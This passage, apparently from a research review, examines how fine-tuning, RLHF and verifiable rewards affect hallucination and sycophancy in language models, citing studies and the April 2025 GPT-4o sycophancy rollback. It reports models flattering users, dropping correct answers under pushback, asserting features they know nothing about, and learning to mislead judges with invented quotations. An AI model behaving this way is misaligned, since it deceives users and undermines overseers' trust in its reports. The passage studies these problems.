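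Reinforcement learning with $c = 0$ therefore teaches the same guessing that Goldberg blames on demonstrations. His argument needs a reward that makes a wrong answer worse than no answer, and the size of that difference matters. According to The Decoder, Schulman said the reward model OpenAI was using in 2023 was weak in this respect, because it predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better or more correct that answer was.

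#### Grading without a penalty

Most tests of language models are also scored with $c = 0$. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing a hallucination.

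Kalai and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table apply the formula above to their figures, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

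If only right answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model, although it made almost three times as many errors. With any substantial penalty for errors, it scores far lower. The newer model still guessed too much for $c = 1$, since only 46% of its answers were right. At that penalty, a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and beaten both.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence threshold $t$. Rearranging the formula above gives the matching penalty for a wrong answer, $t/(1-t)$. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) In the 2026 version, they call a test that states its penalties an "open rubric" and suggest making open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks, because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

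The mathematics shows what a test rewards. The 2025 paper also argues that developers train their models to do well on such tests, and that this keeps the models hallucinating. This claim about incentives is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it. A developer can use one reward in training and publish results under another.

### Training a model on facts it lacks

Goldberg's essay reports no experiments, and one reader objected in the comments that the InstructGPT paper's results contradicted its argument. The paper's supervised model had made things up less often than both the base model and the models trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only at the largest model size. But the InstructGPT figures came from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument does not cover such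 tasks.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a more direct test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used questions generated from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?", and first tested which answers the model could already give. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the questions. They sorted the known facts into three grades, from "highly known", where the most probable answer was right all ten times, down to "weakly known", where the most probable answer was never right but at least one random sample was.

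They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. Every training answer was true. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could get them right only by using what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when it did best on a separate set of test questions, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to its test score at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the more unknown facts the training set contained, the worse it did on the test.

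The clearest comparison is between copies of the model that were each trained on one category of fact, sorted by how well the model already knew it. The copy trained on "maybe known" facts, for which the model's most probable answer was right only some of the time, scored 43.6% early in training and 43.2% after 50 passes. The copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Its accuracy on highly known facts dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%, so training on true statements had made it forget, or at least stop producing, about 40% of the facts it had known best.

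Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the results. Learning a whole training set of known facts raised test accuracy by about 7.3 percentage points, while learning a whole set of unknown facts lowered it by about 8.3. The effects were smaller for kinds of question that never appeared in training, with a gain of 3.2 points and a loss of 3.0. So learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

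These results support the warning about new facts, but they don't quite test Schulman's mechanism. He was concerned with questions a model can't answer, but here the model got worse at questions it could answer. The standard experiment didn't let the model abstain, so a model that lacked a fact would be wrong however it had been trained. The harm also grew as the model memorised individual facts, a kind of learning Goldberg had called harmless.

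Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge, and they cite as evidence that the effect also appeared on unrelated questions. Storing arbitrary new facts may instead have disturbed the old ones, which could also affect unrelated questions. The researchers tested only one model, partly because sorting the facts took more than 15 million runs.

Later work supports the finding but leaves the explanation open. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates types of knowledge that earlier experiments had mixed together in training. It describes a result by Sun and colleagues, also from 2025, that after a model had learned new facts, the answers to them became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. That looks more like new facts spilling over into other questions than a general habit of guessing.

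### What comes out when the answer is missing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to Schulman's claim by studying questions the model couldn't answer. They proposed that a model that can't connect a question with its answer can still reduce its loss by learning a "blind guess", the single set of probabilities that works best across all the unfamiliar training examples. It should then use this guess for any unfamiliar question.

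In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small base model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose answers are A, B, C or D. In the first copy's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, they were always B or C. Both copies mostly picked the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers moved towards 25% for each letter and the second's towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

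With open trivia questions they compared three ways of labelling the training data:

- When every question had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. This is the behaviour that Schulman and Goldberg predicted.
- When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their label, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to questions chosen without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on everything.

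Demonstrations that express doubt have to be paired with the questions the model can't answer, and an ordinary demonstrator doesn't know which questions those are.

Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and varied only the reward for abstaining. A correct answer scored +2 and an error −3. When abstaining also scored −3, any chance of being right made answering the better choice, and the models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering was the better choice only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the models abstained on unfamiliar questions. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so feedback on a model's own answers stopped the guessing only when the reward made guessing worse than abstaining.

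### Is reinforcement learning required?

Developers can find out which facts a model has learned by asking it questions, as Gekhman and colleagues did. This undercuts Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning, which assumes that developers don't know this. Zhang, Diao and colleagues had already built a supervised method on the same idea in *R-Tuning* (2023). They ran the pretrained model once on all the training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to the rest, and fine-tuned it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

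The R-Tuning experiments used average precision, a score that is high when a model's most confident answers are the right ones. Across three model sizes, two sets of questions, and topics both inside and outside the training set, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Six of those gains were under a percentage point. The three largest, between 10 and 17 points, were all on the largest model, LLaMA-13B.

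Gekhman and colleagues tried something similar with a training set of half known and half unknown facts, replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know".

| Labels for unknown facts | Stopped early: answered | Accuracy when answering | After 50 passes: answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 43.0% | 100% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 55.6% | 61.8% |

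The model with "I don't know" labels no longer became less accurate with long training, but it did give up some right answers. When stopped early, it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, while its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. It would score lower on a test that counts only right answers, but it scores higher under the scoring rule above if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.2 points.

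Supervised training can even teach a model to abstain below a chosen accuracy threshold. A developer who wants the behaviour that $c = 3$ rewards can sample the model several times on each question and use "I don't know" as the training answer wherever the model is right less than 75% of the time. So the claim that developers must use a reinforcement learning algorithm is too strong, at least for short questions.

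Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, which gives his argument some protection. R-Tuning arguably includes a scoring step, because it compares the model's answers with a key. But Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that labels questions by how much ten of the model's own answers disagree, with no scorer judging them, and it generally did better than the original. Goldberg's argument still holds in one respect, which is that the training labels have to depend on what this particular model knows, and that requires sampling its answers. Those samples can be used to penalize errors explicitly or to relabel the training set.

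Reinforcement learning still has some practical advantages. The model's knowledge may change during training, as it did in Gekhman's experiment. R-Tuning fixes its labels before training, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling the current model. A model that never abstains can't earn a reward for abstaining, but a learned reward may get round this by giving partial credit for small steps towards doubt. *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, an informal blog post by kalomaze, describes one such run with Qwen3-8B, a small model that usually treated invented researchers as real when asked about them. The reward favoured doubt about invented people and confident answers about real ones. An early attempt with an unbalanced mix of the two made the model more likely to deny knowing real people. After kalomaze balanced the mix and stopped trying to maximise the score, the model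 learned to doubt the invented people without this side effect.

The case for feedback is stronger for long answers. A biography may contain twenty facts, of which the model knows twelve, so "I don't know" would be the wrong label. A demonstration matched to the model's knowledge would have to include those twelve and leave out the other eight, and Kang and colleagues note that such texts would be expensive to collect. A reward can instead be based on the number of true and false facts in whatever the model writes. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, so including a fact raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

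Checking every fact during training was too slow, so they trained reward models to predict the score, and Schulman's problem recurred in one of them. That reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Some of these answers contained true facts that the reward model could not check, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. The other reward model learned from answers by Llama 2 7B, the base model it was built on. Unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so it learned to score them low.

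| Share of generated facts that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The best models stated at least as many true facts as the supervised ones and far fewer false ones, so they didn't reach these figures just by writing less. But the supervised models had trained on ordinary biographies and plot summaries, which weren't limited to what Llama 2 knew. The experiment therefore shows that feedback worked better than the kind of demonstration Schulman warned about, but it doesn't show how well demonstrations matched to the model's knowledge would have done.

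## Does human approval reward truth or the appearance of truth?

Kang and colleagues found that a reward model makes mistakes when it scores claims it can't check. Human raters have the same difficulty. Someone comparing two biographies of an obscure chemist is unlikely to know what year she was born. If the rater prefers the biography that gives a year, the reward model learns to give higher scores to biographies that include one, whether or not it is correct.

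A comparison carries information about the facts only if the rater knows them or looks them up. Suppose a rater sees one true answer and one false one. With probability $k$ the rater can tell which is true, and picks it. Otherwise the rater goes by appearances and picks the false one with probability $q$. The true answer then wins with probability

$$k + (1-k)(1-q)$$

Let $k$ be the share of comparisons in which the rater can tell which answer is true, and $q$ the chance that a rater who can't tell picks the false one. The true answer wins a majority of comparisons only when $k$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2q)$, which is never more than a half. If the false answer looks no better than the true one, $q$ is 0.5 and any $k$ above zero is enough. Raters who guess then only add noise, which narrows the reward gap without reversing it, and developers can average the noise away by collecting more comparisons.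 If the false answer looks better and $q$ is 0.8, $k$ must be above 37.5%. Below that, collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because raters keep making the same mistake.

For example, suppose that 80% of people who don't know Australia's capital would pick Sydney over Canberra, that the model initially gives Canberra a 70% probability, and that $\beta = 0.5$. If a quarter of the raters know the answer, Canberra wins 40% of comparisons and training lowers its probability to about 51%. If half know, Canberra wins 60% of comparisons and its probability rises to about 84%.

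### What InstructGPT gained

Truthfulness improved in the first large test of RLHF on general instructions, in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3, the supervised model and InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, which is built on popular misconceptions. Automatic graders marked whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The results below are for the largest models, with six worked examples in the prompt.

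| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| InstructGPT | 69% | 2% | 29% |

Supervised training removed about a third of the false answers, but mostly by replacing them with replies that told the user nothing. RLHF removed more of them and replaced them with informative answers, so on this test feedback improved accuracy beyond what the demonstrations had achieved.

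The comparison depends on the prompt, however. When the researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the supervised model gave untrue answers 15% of the time and InstructGPT 39%. InstructGPT's answers were still both true and informative more often, at 32% compared with 21% for the supervised model.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also included some next-token training on GPT-3's original corpus, to preserve its other skills. At the largest model size, a version without this addition gave true answers more often than InstructGPT under every prompt tested. The corpus may pull the model back towards popular errors, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. At the smallest size, InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than GPT-3.

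Ouyang and colleagues also measured hallucination on "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising, where raters can check answers against the supplied text, so $k$ should be high. GPT-3 hallucinated in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also included the supervised model. Its table, which combines model sizes, gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the supervised model and 17% for InstructGPT. RLHF therefore more than doubled the supervised model's hallucination rate on tasks where raters had the evidence in front of them.

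The labelers' instructions may explain this. While collecting the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and it reversed the order only for the final evaluations. A summary with an invented detail can seem more helpful than a sparse one. So raters must be able to check the facts and also base their choices on them.

Rewarding models for appearing careful can also go wrong. OpenAI asked labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the reward model to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 replied that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors it would depend on. That is less absurd, but it misses the fairly clear answer that the pumpkin is destroyed. When asked why it is important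 to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT attributed several theories to "some experts" and never pointed out that people don't do this.

### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic when it adapts its answer to what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked factual questions, then replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

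Accuracy also fell, by up to 27%, when the user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure". Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. In another test, the researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each under another poet's name. The assistants often accepted the false attribution. These errors differ from those in a base model's corpus because the model can produce the right answer and gives the wrong one only after the user has expressed a view.

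Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published preference data to find out which kinds of answers raters favour. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from those labels. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters favoured truthful answers, but also answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

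Raters who value both truth and agreement could push a model toward either, and both happened in experiments with Claude 2's preference model. When the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, the model deferred less often to users' wrong suggestions and false attributions. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to defer to false attributions and to praise whatever text the user liked.

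Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model scores true answers above answers that agree with the user. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two corrections, one with an explanation and one without. The model scored the agreeing answer above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Both corrections were true, so much of the difference between 95% and 45% comes from how well the answers were argued. The researchers also chose each agreeing answer because it scored highest of 4,096 attempts, so these figures are close to a worst case.

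When crowd-workers compared answers that agreed with a misconception to answers that corrected it and explained why, they mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers barred them from using the internet. The result therefore measures how well people can tell truth from persuasive falsehood without looking anything up, which is the situation where $k$ is low.

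### From a biased comparison to a biased model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference for agreement among raters makes the trained model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the starting probability that the model agrees. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. At the optimum of RLHF, the probability of agreeing changes by

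$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The model becomes more sycophantic exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and the size of the change depends heavily on $p$. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that agrees half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time, while one that agrees 1% of the time rises only to about 7%. Biased raters therefore have fairly little effect on a model that already answers firmly whatever the user thinks, and next-token training can supply some of that firmness.

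Gentle optimisation favours whichever group of answers has the higher average reward, while strong optimisation gives more weight to the few best-scoring answers. Suppose every answer that corrects the user has a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers have −1 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, have 4. Agreeing answers then average −0.75, so gentle optimisation ($\beta = 10$) makes the model less sycophantic. Under stronger optimisation ($\beta = 1$), the charming 5% outweigh the other agreeing answers and training makes the model more sycophantic.

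Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, rather than on how many pairs the agreeing answer wins. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction. So a few falsehoods that nearly every rater rejects can outweigh many that raters mildly like.

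Shapira and colleagues used questions from Sharma's test to compare how publicly available reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake and answers that correct it. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers of each kind. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then sampled several answers from a supervised model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest. The same reward model can thus make a chatbot more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority.

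They also propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising on a given prompt is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. This part of the paper is only theoretical, although earlier experiments by other researchers did reduce sycophancy by penalising agreement. But the penalty can only be applied if someone knows which of the users' beliefs are false.

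#### How much of it comes from the raters?

Sharma and colleagues noticed that sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must contribute too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows open models through each stage of training and finds that much of their sycophancy is present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, while preference training often has little or no effect on it. In two of the three model families studied, the preference data were about as sycophantic on average as the fine-tuning demonstrations.

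*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model families. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The habit comes from post-training, but that includes SFT, so the result fits with *Don't Blame The Preferences*. A model could learn the habit without any ratings, by imitating demonstrators who politely give way to users.

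These findings don't contradict Shapira's analysis, in which optimisation only amplifies agreement that the model already produces, but they make it harder to blame raters for all of that agreement. The measurements are also less comparable than the shared word "sycophancy" suggests. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure it and point out that current studies don't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

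### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A public example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found the new version excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

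Users' thumbs ratings differ from hired labelers' ratings because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse. A user who has just stated a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not hold the same belief. They didn't test the conjecture, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the incident is what we would expect if the conjecture were true.

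### Confident, detailed and indifferent to the facts

Raters can reward an answer for sounding true even when the user has expressed no opinion. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models answer the same requests in more and less assertive tones, then asked crowd-workers to mark factual errors. Relative to what more careful annotators found, the crowd-workers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. An assertive tone therefore biases raters even when they are asked directly about facts. Factual errors also had too little influence on overall preference scores. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, which would fit with the loss of calibration after RLHF.

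In a 2024 study of how to make post-training more factual, Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that the usual combination of SFT and reinforcement learning doesn't improve factual accuracy and often leads models to make more false statements. They blame SFT on unfamiliar facts, as Schulman and Goldberg did, but also rewards that favour longer and more detailed answers. Under such a reward, a model that can state only three facts about someone correctly can get a higher reward by adding three invented ones, provided that raters don't notice they are false.

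Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to truth directly in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They estimated the probability that a model assigns to a statement, and recorded whether the model asserted the statement to a user. Their "bullshit index" is

$$1 - |\rho|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if the model's assertions follow its own estimates, and near 1 if they bear no relation to them. A consistent liar would also have an index near 0, since asserting exactly what one thinks false gives a correlation of −1. In a simulated shop where the model advised customers on products, the index rose after RLHF. The model had become readier to claim that a product had a feature the customer wanted, including when it had no information about the feature.

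This finding separates two explanations for a false answer. RLHF could damage the model's knowledge, which would make its estimates worse, or it could make the model's statements depend less on those estimates. A higher index means the second has happened. But the model was playing a shop assistant, a role with an obvious motive to please, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary questions.

### A disputed experiment on misleading raters

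*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that ordinary RLHF can unintentionally teach models to convince people of wrong answers. Its experiments used programming problems and questions about long stories. People had a few minutes to judge each answer from models before and after RLHF. RLHF raised their approval but not the models' accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems.

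Researchers who later tried to build on this work found problems in its code. The program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could process 4,096, and the remaining part usually didn't contain the answer. During reinforcement learning, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the story. When the researchers repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it, often with invented quotations.

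They then reran one of the story experiments. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text greatly lowers accuracy, but it may not fully explain the original result. The researchers didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming models, where the limit had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

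The paper's first author replied that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning software, and that developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do it. He said the story was deliberately withheld from the reward model because real raters often have no time to read a long source. He still regards the deception as unintended, but accepts that others may disagree about what counts as intended. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these conditions, and that judges in the earlier studies he cites had other help in checking an argument.

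The judges in the original study accepted more wrong answers after training, and the critique doesn't refute that. But a reward model without the story has a $k$ close to zero, and a language model without the story can do little except guess and argue well. The experiment is therefore evidence about feedback from judges who can't check the answers, but weak evidence of how much RLHF with informed raters misleads people. The critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

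Human approval can fail to reflect a real improvement in accuracy, as well as reward a false appearance of one. In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers rewarded only actual correctness. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the model had learned to give right answers without learning to explain them, so judges often marked that they were unsure.

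### Giving raters better evidence

One way to help raters check a model's answers is to show them the evidence. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers. Raters could compare each claim with the quotations instead of relying on memory. They preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

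DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also backed its answers with verbatim quotations. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of a set of factual search questions and 67% of a set of Reddit questions. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

Neither project shows how much the better ratings contributed, because searching also gives the model facts it lacked. DeepMind's researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA and warned that a claim backed by evidence can still be false, since web pages repeat misconceptions. When a model cites sources, raters can check whether a passage supports a claim, which they do far more reliably than judging whether the claim is true, but the model still chooses the source.

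Newer forms of assistance use a second model to help the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same kind of long-story questions as the disputed experiment and judges who again couldn't read the story. Two models argued for opposite answers and could attack each other's case, and a tool marked which of their quotations really came from the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two options, where chance is 50%. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

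OpenAI's CriticGPT, released in 2024, writes critiques of code to help the people who rate that code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did this less often than it did alone.

A better judge doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to agree with users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each, and used different judges to choose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's preference model were sycophantic. With a perfect judge, which always preferred a truthful answer, about 25% still were, presumably because the model never produced a truthful answer in those cases.

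## How much accuracy do checkable rewards add?

Human raters can reward a false answer because it sounds right, so one remedy is to replace their approval with verifiable rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form for training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

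The program checks for a match differently depending on the subject. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference, so 0.5 passes where the key has 1/2. For code, it runs the model's code on unit tests and checks only the results. For short factual questions, it can require the two strings to be identical, but then "JFK" fails where the key has "John F. Kennedy". Some researchers therefore use a second language model to check whether the answer and the key mean the same thing.

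None of these checks depends on whether anyone likes the answer. The key is fixed before the model answers, so a confident tone or a flattering opening doesn't increase the reward. The second language model compares an answer with the key instead of picking the answer it prefers, so it isn't a rater in the earlier sense. In the formula for raters, a good key pushes $k$, the chance that the judge can tell which answer is true, close to 1, though people still have to write the key.

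### Right-or-wrong rewards

Most studies of these rewards start from a chat model. Damani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, so their results compare next-token training alone with next-token training plus a checkable reward. One run used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. They supplied these paragraphs along with irrelevant ones, and sometimes removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Another run used 15,000 mathematics problems.

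| Training questions | Same kind of task: before | After | Other tasks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 47.8% | 52.5% |

These gains are large on the tasks the reward covered. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish with an answer in the required form, and we can't tell from the figures whether the rest is new ability. On other tasks, including general knowledge and science questions, training on HotpotQA added almost nothing and training on mathematics added nearly five points.

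The trained models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. After the HotpotQA run, the model was wrong on 37% of questions, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same gap. The trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The base model had a larger gap, 0.53, because it was almost as confident and wrong more often. The earlier finding that base models are well calibrated concerned the probabilities they give to answers, whereas here the models had to state their confidence in words, so the two findings are compatible.

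### Paying for "I don't know"

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier threshold formula, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

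Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores 0, so it is above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If abstaining and being wrong both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from a group made up only of abstentions and wrong answers.

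The researchers trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks, both with and without retrieved documents. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta had already post-trained this model, so the first row doesn't show results for a base model.

| Further training | No documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
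|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers both with and without documents, but for different reasons. Without documents, the original model was right on about 38% of the questions it chose to answer. The trained model answered every question and was right on 37%, so it gained right answers by guessing more often. With documents, training raised accuracy on answered questions from 41% to 52%, which suggests that the model got better at finding answers in a text.

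TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings. Without documents, the whole reduction came from abstention, and the share of right answers fell slightly. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% while wrong ones fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. So when a model has to rely on memory, this reward makes it better at declining questions it would get wrong, but doesn't add facts. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL version of Llama abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrong.

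Raising the reward for abstaining led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, as the formula predicts. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents provided, these rewards produced abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%, and wrong-answer rates of 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%.

Continuing to train the model on its own current answers also mattered. When Wei and colleagues instead used DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, the model with documents still gave wrong answers 51.1% of the time. Collecting new comparisons after each round lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. Adding labels for questions that the model couldn't answer before training didn't improve on the plain three-way reward. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

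### Scoring stated confidence

Abstention forces the developer to choose one threshold for everybody. A doctor and a pub quiz team might want different ones. Damani and colleagues instead trained the model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, with the reward

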